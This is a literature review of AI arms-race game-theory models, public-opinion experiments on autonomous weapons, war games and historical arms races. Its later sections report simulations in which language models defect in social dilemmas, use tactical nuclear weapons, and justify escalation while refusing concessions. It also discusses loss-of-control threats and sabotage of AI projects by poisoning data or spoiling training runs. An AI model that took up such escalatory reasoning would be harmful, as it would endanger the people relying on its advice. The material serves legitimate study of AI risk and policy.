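*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper on international races for risky technologies, models a race in which states can wait. Two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. The powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. The payoff is 0 for winning, −1 for each state if there is a disaster, and somewhere in between for losing, depending on enmity. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can deploy it safely, but its rival may win the race in the meantime.

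Stafford and colleagues find that the danger of a close race depends on the rivals' enmity and the laggard's capability. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits unless it catches up, so a close race is the most dangerous kind. But if enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a chance, it gambles on technology it does not understand. They compare it to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. The danger falls if this laggard catches up, because it can then compete with safer technology.

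Making a technology safer can also make a disaster more likely. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with low enmity, the most powerful version has a fixed chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If that chance is below about 17 per cent, both states always deploy the powerful version. If it is above about 20 per cent, both hold off while one is behind, and they choose a weaker version if they draw level. Cutting the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Stafford and colleagues see a similar risk with autonomous weapons, which governments might field too soon because of partial improvements. When enmity is high, states already use the riskiest version, and safety research is more likely to help.

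In their main model, more enmity never reduces the danger, so improving relations is safer advice than helping one side catch up or pull ahead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain that might work instead, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. Each side keeps the bargain because it benefits from doing so, but when being ahead is very valuable, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap between them.

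### How the fear of losing control changes the game

In those models, safety is a matter of degree, but a government deciding whether to join a race either races or doesn't. Its best choice depends on whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, or a trust dilemma, where racing is better only if the rival races.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models a race in which either racing or restraint can be the better choice. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One country is certain to develop AGI first and receives a payoff of *F*, while the other receives a smaller payoff, *S*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls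 to *x*. Accelerated development by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophes such as losing control of the AI, terrorists misusing it, or war.

A country that accelerates while its rival is cautious gains (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) from its better chance of being first, and loses *c*. When the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

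Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and that a cautious country has a 25 per cent chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then gains a country 0.25 × 80, or 20. Suppose also that losing control would do 200 worth of damage to each country, and ignore the other dangers. Then *c* is 10 if leaders think acceleration brings a 5 per cent chance of losing control, and 30 if they think the chance is 15 per cent.

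| What the countries do | A country's payoff if the perceived chance is 5% | Its payoff if the perceived chance is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 60 | 60 |
| **It races alone** | 70 | 50 |
| **It holds back alone** | 30 | 10 |
| **Both race** | 50 | 30 |

If leaders estimate the danger at 5 per cent, racing is better whether the rival holds back (70 against 60) or races (50 against 30), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 per cent, a country whose rival holds back does better to hold back too, and the game is a trust dilemma. The game changes from one to the other at 10 per cent, where *c* is exactly 20. A change in the leaders' estimate is enough to cause this, even if the technology and the rival's behaviour stay the same.

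The more danger a country perceives, the less it needs to trust its rival before holding back. With these numbers, it should hold back only if the probability that its rival will also hold back, multiplied by *c*, is more than 20. That probability must exceed two thirds if the chance of losing control is 15 per cent, but only one third if the chance is 30 per cent.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks. If one government instead put the danger at 15 per cent and the other at 5 per cent, the less worried one would race anyway, and the more worried one would then have to race too. Persuading only Washington or only Beijing of the danger would therefore achieve little.

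A smaller advantage from coming first makes restraint easier. If leads in AI do not last, as Arbel and Tokson argue, the second country might get 60 rather than 20. The gain from racing alone would then fall from 20 to 10, and the game would become a trust dilemma once the perceived chance of losing control passed 5 per cent.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from AI in the meantime. In this version, restraint is hardest to keep when leaders believe AGI is near. In the 5 per cent case, when AGI arrives, a country that races alone gains 10 more than it would under mutual restraint. If each country must pick one pace and keep to it, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, a country will stay cautious only if caution earns it at least 1.1 more per round than racing alone would. If the chance is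 50 per cent, caution must earn it at least 10 more per round. If countries can change pace, a threat to race for ever after the first betrayal makes cooperation easier, but it too is weaker when AGI seems close, because there may be no later rounds in which to carry it out.

### Does one country's caution help?

The cost *c* has no effect on a country whose rival is already racing, because one racer is enough to endanger both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning to the decision of when to invest in AGI. If a catastrophe would harm everyone equally, that harm doesn't affect a country's choice between leading and following. The model therefore contains a "suicide region", where competitors rush ahead although they expect to end up worse off overall. Making whoever deploys unsafe AI privately liable for the damage prevents this in the model, as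 does dividing the prize. A court can impose such liability on a company, but no authority exists to impose it on the United States or China.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a different assumption and gets a more hopeful result. In its model, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause for safety. Catastrophe depends only on how careful the winner was. The risk is 15 per cent if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of researchers, and zero if it paused. A safe win has a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe has a payoff of −*C* for both states. Losing to a careful rival has a payoff of 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if some of the benefits spread. A state that pauses while its rival races may still win, and would then prevent the catastrophe.

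The formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states. Above the lower one, each state prefers to pause if the other does. Above the higher one, each prefers to pause whatever the other does.

| Assumptions | *C* at which a mutual pause is stable | *C* at which pausing is always better |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, and speed matters a great deal** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Winner takes all, and speed matters less** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
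| **Winner's advantage is 30 per cent smaller, and speed matters a great deal** | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9, self-interest alone keeps them from racing. If a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, each state would pause only if it were about 79 per cent sure that the other would too. Roussel and colleagues attribute the figures in the second row to uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their equations, that uncertainty also reduces the advantage a state gets from racing.

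The outcome also depends on the balance of capability. Suppose *C* is 2 and one state is so far ahead that it would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, because its lead is large enough to let it be careful. The laggard races, since this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes the same frustrated laggard. In this case, a leader would be wrong to expect its own restraint to lead its rival to pause.

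Even when both states "pause," one of them still wins the prize, so pausing here is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium under which nobody builds superintelligence. A moratorium would postpone the benefits as well as the danger, and would need a separate calculation.

The two approaches differ on whether a country makes the world safer by being careful while its rival is not. Caution may help if the careful country has a good chance of finishing first anyway, or if its caution slows the spread of dangerous methods. It does little if the rival will soon build the same system regardless, because one country's pause then mainly affects whose AI goes wrong. Roussel and colleagues note that a loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, a possibility their model leaves out.

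### If winning means everything

Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of racing to superintelligence make the race a trust dilemma. They ask what conditions the winner would need to gain a decisive military advantage, rather than estimating the value of winning. The system's abilities would have to grow in a sudden leap, since gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. But a sudden leap would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system that could defeat every army would be an equal threat to its owner if it escaped control.

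Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it sees a chance of just over 11 per cent that its rival will do the same. In the RAND-style example with a 15 per cent chance of losing control, that threshold was two thirds. Both games are trust dilemmas, but the RAND-style one requires much stronger evidence of the rival's good faith. Katzke and Futerman say that their argument holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. The game is still a trust dilemma in that case, but the milder the preference, the more trust the states need.

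These models also show how a country could knowingly risk human extinction. Suppose the United States believes that its own superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. It will then build its own, because that carries the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, without either country having to put humanity's interests above its own.

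The argument's weakest step is from a sudden leap to a serious danger of losing control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. A leader could believe in a decisive advantage, trust the engineers, and put the danger at 2 per cent. At that level, the example above is still a prisoner's dilemma. The argument then depends largely on their other warning, that a rival facing permanent defeat might attack before the project was finished.

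### Deterrence by sabotage

That danger of attack is the basis of a proposal to prevent the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country's bid for superintelligence threatens its rivals because the country may dominate them if it succeeds, and an uncontrolled AI may endanger everyone if it fails. They conclude that rivals will sabotage such a project before it is complete. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack because each could destroy the other in return.

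They describe a ladder of measures, starting with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers spoil a training run. Their model for this is Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme. If that fails, a state could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

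The RAND-style numbers can be used to illustrate why the threat of sabotage might work. In the 5 per cent case, racing alone was worth 70 and mutual restraint 60. Suppose successful sabotage would leave the racer with only 20, and a country expects its rival's sabotage to succeed one time in four. Racing alone is then worth 57.5 on average, less than mutual restraint, so holding back becomes the better choice if the rival does the same. The threat can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma even if neither side becomes more afraid of AI.

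Hendrycks and colleagues prefer deterrence through the threat of sabotage to a voluntary moratorium, which they think would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. They argue that sabotage is easy enough, and defence hard enough, for this kind of deterrence to exist already. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

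Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that outsiders have trouble judging AI progress because it takes place in datasets, private code and company computers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply in effect that spying is easy, since one unknown flaw in the iPhone or Slack would expose most companies. But even spies who read every message might be unable to tell whether the next training run will produce a decisive leap or a small improvement, because the developers may not know either.

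For sabotage to deter, the victim also has to recognize it. Hendrycks and colleagues count the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage because it helps hide an attack, but it also makes deterrence harder. If engineers mistake sabotage for a software fault, the attack delays the project without deterring anyone. The opposite mistake may lead their government to retaliate for an attack that never happened. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, makes the related point that threats to punish attacks on AI projects lose much of their force when a cyberattack or an assassination can stay secret.

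It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. A project's owners can hide or fortify facilities and keep copies of their software elsewhere, and destroying a data centre would not destroy its designers' knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff as a temporary delay that gives states a reason to accept inspections. Without inspections, rivals would have to repeat the sabotage each time a project recovered, and each attack would risk war.

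The most serious objection to sabotage is that it is a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from growing stronger when that rival is not about to attack. Nuclear deterrence requires a state only to strike back, but to sabotage a rival it must strike first, in peacetime, based on a forecast. Katzke and Futerman fear that a state might wrongly expect to keep such an attack limited by using cyber or conventional weapons. These milder options could make an attack more likely, since leaders might think it would not provoke full retaliation.

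Hendrycks and colleagues support the claim that states consider such measures by noting that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both target countries kept their weapons. These cases support the claim that leaders will consider preventive attack, but count against expecting rivals to carry one out.

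James Fearon thinks nuclear forces could survive even superintelligence. In his essay in the collection, he adds that a first strike against them would be too complicated to test beforehand, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If he is right, a country could survive coming second, and would have less reason to race or to bomb the country in front. A country that wrongly feared being disarmed could still start a war, so Mueller suggests combining defences and threats with reassurance, such as sharing technology so that a rival has something to lose by attacking.

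### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is a greater danger than speed, which most of this literature treats as the problem. During that period, governments would know that something important was coming but could not tell how far their rivals had got. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other through repeated crises. She thinks governments would spend less time guessing if developers moved faster and more openly.

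Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and learn how a blockade or sanctions might look to the other side. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on what would happen if one of them took a particular step. She assumes moderate openness, in which governments can see test results, the amount of computing power in use and other signs of progress, but she does not expect anyone to publish all their code.

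In the same book, Miles Brundage thinks that speed causes the danger, because competitors save time by neglecting safety and security, and the consequences get worse as systems become more capable. He expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. The difference affects Kreps's argument, because hurrying would remove decades of uncertainty on her timetable but very little on his.

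Kreps also argues for openness and acceleration together, though one does not require the other. Openness could reduce uncertainty without speeding up the race, while a faster race would give companies and armies more reason to keep secrets. She acknowledges that a country that discloses its progress may suffer if its rival does not, and calls this a genuine prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh's finding about hidden capabilities supports her preference for openness but not acceleration. Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests that openness could make rivals more reckless if they cannot respond to each other's moves.

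### The beliefs that make racing rational

These models turn a vague argument about racing into questions that a government could ask its advisers. How likely is a loss of control, and how much of that danger would remain if only the rival raced? How much would the country lose by coming second? How soon might the race end, and how sure is the government that its rival would keep to an agreement? An official who favours racing must be assuming some answers to these questions, and others can challenge those answers.

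But calculation cannot establish how leaders actually answer these questions. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about uncontrolled AI. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the British AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. This is good evidence of public concern, but much weaker evidence about the people who would decide whether to race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who means that literally sees little value in coming second, although the slogan doesn't show how dangerous he thinks the race is.

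The models also treat each country as one person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues admit this is a simplification, because an American president also has to consider the next election and may value a short-term success that harms the country later. The domestic concerns of a Chinese leader are different, as are the concerns of a company's directors.

A mistaken belief can be enough to start the race. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government certain that China is racing would still be acting rationally, given its beliefs, if it accelerated, and China would then face a real American race.

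## Experiments and war games: do people and AI models arm out of fear?

Researchers use experiments and war games to test the early steps of the security dilemma, from fear of a rival to a decision to arm. In an experiment, they tell some people that a rival is building a weapon, say nothing about it to others, and compare how many in each group want their own country to build one. In a war game, they put people or language models in charge of imaginary states and record what they do. These methods allow comparisons that history doesn't, since nobody can rerun a real arms race with calmer governments, but the participants have nothing real at stake.

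### Hearing that others are building the weapons

In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. She reports in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that a majority opposed them, including a majority of military personnel.

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firm that opposition was. Respondents who were given reasons to think the weapons necessary, such as protecting American troops, supported them more than a comparison group given none. News that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology had the same effect. Horowitz says in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* that people's moral qualms then went away "all of a sudden".

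Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only arguments in favour of the weapons. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had told some respondents the weapons were no more effective than others. He did not test a version in which they were less effective, because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them. He also used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, though his comparison group answered much as Carpenter's respondents had. The two disagree mainly about whether such a survey can reveal a public's moral views. That question matters less for an arms race, because a government that wants a weapon will make the kind of arguments Horowitz tested.

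*AI on the Battlefield?* describes a newer experiment with 2,500 Americans, who by then knew more about AI. Respondents became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals were already developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. The paper concludes that security concerns can override opposition to these weapons. But an ally's weapons are not normally a threat, so fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some respondents may have concluded that the weapons must work, or that there was little point in keeping a taboo that friendly countries had dropped.

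In a Gallup poll reported by Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When asked what they would think if other nations developed the weapons first, support rose by 14 points to a majority of 53 per cent, and opposition fell to 32 per cent. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), which gives the sample as 3,128 adults. These figures compare answers to two questions, not two randomly chosen groups, and the second question may itself suggest that a change of mind is reasonable.

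Support for AI weapons can depend as much on how the question is worded as on who the rival is. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults by ITIF (2026), an American technology-policy think tank, only 21 per cent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. Yet 71 per cent agreed that it should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use them, even if it never deployed them. Most respondents probably thought of such a programme as defensive. A foreign government would see American laboratories building autonomous weapons and would have only a promise that the weapons would not be deployed.

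Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target influenced opinion in similar ways in all four countries, but whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This is compatible with Horowitz's result, because Horowitz varied whether the enemy had the weapons, not who the enemy was. People may care less about what kind of opponent they face than about lacking weapons the opponent has.

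*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and Taiwan. It covered six military uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to weapons that kill without human control. Those weapons were the least popular use in every country. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of military AI, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to be less supportive. They suggest that some respondents regard a dangerous technology as one their country must have. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive.

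Both findings fit the security dilemma, but they are correlations. People who worry about many things may fear both AI and Russia and want strong armed forces, without one worry causing the other. The strongest predictor of support for military uses of AI was the belief that AI is beneficial in general, rather than fear.

### The "race with China" message

An early experiment, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested the argument that the United States must stay ahead of China. Researchers randomly divided 2,000 Americans into four groups. One read a short article urging heavy investment in AI to stay ahead. Another read Elon Musk's warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, a third read a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity, and the fourth read no article. Everyone then rated two policies: investing more in military AI even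 if that worsened the race, and cooperating with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

The stay-ahead article had little effect. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. Hawking's warning described the same danger but had no clear effect. The messenger may have mattered, or one of the results may be due to chance.

The experiment cannot show that talk of a race has no effect, because all four groups first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. The people who then read the stay-ahead article were reading about the race for a second time. A better test would have left the race out of the comparison group's introduction.

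Respondents weakly agreed with both policies, and their answers on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Similarly, in *AI on the Battlefield?*, news of foreign competition made people more willing to build the weapons but did not change their support for global limits on them. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries chose between sets of AI rules whose features varied at random. They preferred international to national regulation, more strongly for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing.

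These answers resemble the preferences in a trust dilemma, because Gallup's respondents leaned against the weapons until they imagined other countries having them. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would have wanted the weapons whether or not other countries had them. The match is imperfect because Gallup's first question did not say that other countries were holding back, and some respondents probably assumed that they were not.

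Americans' views on the wider AI race also depend on what pollsters ask. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of the 2,000 people surveyed rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. In April 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported on a poll that made voters choose, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The two findings are compatible, since someone can dislike the thought of China leading and still think unsafe AI is worse.

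RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about America leading in it but were no more worried about China leading. It infers that the worry comes from broader attitudes to China. If so, reassuring Americans about a particular Chinese AI programme might do little to calm them.

One proposed remedy for the security dilemma is to ask people to see the situation as their rival does. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran an experiment on this in China and the United States, reported in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, and found that the effect of taking the rival's perspective depends on what people already believe. This is plausible, since a person who is sure that the rival wants conquest will imagine an aggressor's thoughts.

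Most of these studies measure ordinary people's opinions, and many respondents had probably never thought about the subject. Horowitz warns that such answers may not reflect settled attitudes. Ministers and generals also have intelligence reports, budgets and careers to consider, so the surveys are better evidence of what a government could persuade voters to accept than of what leaders would decide. They suggest that pointing to a rival's weapons would help a government a great deal in winning voters' support.

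### People playing governments

In a war game, unlike a survey, other players respond to each choice. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies while the technology becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, but these often came under strain.

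The game shows that players who begin as competitors can negotiate, which a survey could not reveal. It is weaker evidence of how often real governments would negotiate, because the designers decide how dangerous the technology is and what an agreement can achieve. People who spend a day on such a game may also already worry about AI more than most ministers do. To learn what makes teams cooperate, researchers would have to run many games that differed in only one respect, such as whether teams could inspect each other's projects.

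*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same US–China crisis to national security experts and to language models. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. They also took little account of differences between opponents. If this is typical, a game between models is a poor substitute for a game between people. It is still useful because officials may soon ask models for advice in a crisis.

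### Language models and the prisoner's dilemma

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about AI risks, each structured as a simple game. In one, the player is the defence minister of a mid-sized state whose laboratories already fly drones that can kill without human confirmation. The minister must choose between verifiable limits on such weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

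That is one story with two models' answers. The full set has 490 prisoner's dilemmas on many subjects and 317 stag hunts, or trust dilemmas. Each model mostly played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often some of the models made the choice that was best for both players together.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98% | 70% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 84% | 84% |
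| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 85% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 8% | 26% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% |
| **Average of all 15** | 47% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Flash came closest to what game theory predicts. It usually defected in the prisoner's dilemmas and cooperated in the stag hunts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated less often in the stag hunts than in the prisoner's dilemmas. The only reason to defect in a stag hunt is doubt that the other player will cooperate, so mistrust may lead these two models to defect more often than temptation does. But the stories for the two games also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

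Small changes in presentation had large effects. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models made the self-interested choice in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. Adding payoffs to the stories also made several models less cooperative. An official who described an arms race to a model in words might therefore get different advice from one who gave it a table of numbers for the same situation.

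Cobben and colleagues then changed the rules for six of the models. Adding a trusted mediator, who privately recommends an action to each player, helped most, raising the share of good outcomes across all the games from 62 to about 93 per cent. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points, partly because they backfired in chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to give way and both suffer most if neither does. Models that expected the other player to give way often pressed on, and the share of mutual disasters rose from 6 to 38 per cent. Non-binding messages raised that share to 26 per cent.

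The mediator's success is less encouraging than it looks, because the models only had to read that a trusted mediator existed, whereas the United States and China would have to find one. Cooperation was also easier because the models played against copies of themselves. When different models played each other, results were 6 points worse on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. A government that took advice from a cooperative model could lose out to a rival advised by a less scrupulous one.

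The defence minister's story also assumes that the player's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival holds back, a point that experts dispute. This assumption makes the game a prisoner's dilemma by definition. The models' answers therefore show how they act when given those preferences, not whether real ministers have them.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne's models had longer to react to each other. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell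 that this was an accident.

Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, so each led a state 14 times.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both after accidents |

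Even when losing, no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. After 268 nuclear threats and attacks, the other side reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

Some of the models' written reasoning describes the security dilemma directly. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and it chose to de-escalate. In another, against a copy of itself, it described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but still chose an expanded nuclear campaign. Its stated reason was that backing down would teach every rival that pressure worked.

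Trust did not reliably help either. The two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2, which also rated each other as credible, played for the full 40 turns. In games without a deadline against other models, GPT-5.2 was credible mainly because it kept showing restraint. Its opponents took advantage of this, and it lost all four games. A rival that is certain of a state's restraint may have no reason to attack out of fear, but a greedy rival could still exploit that restraint.

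Payne's simulation tests behaviour in a crisis after both sides have built their arsenals, so it cannot show whether models would start an arms race. The scenarios also push players towards conflict. In some, a rising power is told that its opportunity may not come again, or a leader is threatened with the fall of the regime, and every game ends with a winner and a loser. Real leaders can settle for less than victory, and they have families and cities to lose. With only 21 games, a few unusual matches could change the rates considerably.

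GPT-5.2's results are the clearest warning for governments. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, but in all eight of its appearances in games with one, winning six of them. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed. But officials who had tested the model only on open-ended crises would have considered it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and would have had no reason to expect it to recommend nuclear weapons when time was short.

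## Does military AI spending look like past arms races?

Surveys and war games suggest how people might respond to a rival's weapons. Judging whether governments are arming faster than usual requires data on military budgets and production, and the answer depends on the baseline used for comparison.

### How fast is a race?

Scharre's case against the phrase "AI arms race" rests on Michael Wallace's 1979 article *Arms Races and Escalation*. Wallace required that rivalry drive abnormally fast growth in military spending, that the countries be roughly comparable in strength, and that their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet the last two conditions, so the rate of growth is the harder test. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and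 growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about 14 years at 5 per cent annual growth, seven years at 10 per cent and three years at 25 per cent.

According to Richardson's figures, the combined budgets of Europe's two pre-1914 alliances grew by 3 per cent in 1910, 5 per cent in 1911, 11 per cent in 1912 and 21 per cent in 1913, without adjusting for inflation. An official applying Wallace's threshold at the time would have seen nothing unusual until 1912.

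Wallace studied whether arms races lead to war. He took 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and checked whether the two sides had been in an arms race beforehand.

| | Ended in war | Did not end in war |
|---|---|---|
| **After an arms race** | 23 | 5 |
| **Without an arms race** | 3 | 68 |

War followed 82 per cent of the disputes in the first row and 4 per cent of those in the second. That difference is unusually large for research on the causes of war, but other researchers soon found reasons to doubt it. Wallace had split large wars into pairs of countries, so he counted each world war many times, even though some of those pairs fought only because an ally did. He had also measured a race by multiplying the growth rates of the two countries' spending, so a country whose spending rose by 30 per cent a year could count as racing against one whose spending rose by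 3 per cent.

In 1983 the political scientist Paul Diehl repeated the test, combining disputes that belonged to the same war and counting a build-up only if both sides were arming fast. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed such a build-up ended in war, and about three quarters of the wars began without one. Susan Sample later found that before 1945 war between major powers was more likely after a build-up, but by much less than Wallace had thought, and she found no clear link in the nuclear age. Even the weaker link may not be causal, because governments that expect a war have good reason to arm for it.

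This criticism weakens the finding more than it weakens the thresholds. The thresholds are a convention for telling an arms race from ordinary modernisation, and they remain useful even if most races end peacefully.

### Battleships, and missiles that did not exist

Germany began to build a large battle fleet in 1898. Its naval spending rose from £7.4 million in 1900 to £20.6 million in 1910, or about 11 per cent a year, while Britain's rose from £29.2 million to £40.4 million, or about 3 per cent a year. Britain started far ahead, so it could keep its lead with slower growth, at least for a while. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all older ones obsolete. Germany now had a chance to catch up because Britain's own older battleships were obsolete too.

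In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year. The British Admiralty feared that the Germans were secretly building even faster, and in 1909 the government agreed to order eight ships in one year, after crowds took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." The extra German ships never appeared. When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers, and Germany had 17. This is a clear case of action and reaction, since each government could point to the rival ships it was responding to. But Germany had already begun to move money from its navy to its army by 1912, so the naval race alone cannot explain the war.

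Half a century later, the United States armed itself against a Soviet lead that did not exist. After the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four.

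The United States kept building and ended up with 1,054 intercontinental missiles. Fear of a Soviet lead had started the programme but cannot explain why it continued once officials knew there was no such lead. Promises to voters, pressure from the air force and the wish for a margin of safety were part of the reason. The fear was mistaken, but it helped to start an arms race, as the Soviet Union then began a serious build-up of its own and passed the American total by about 1970.

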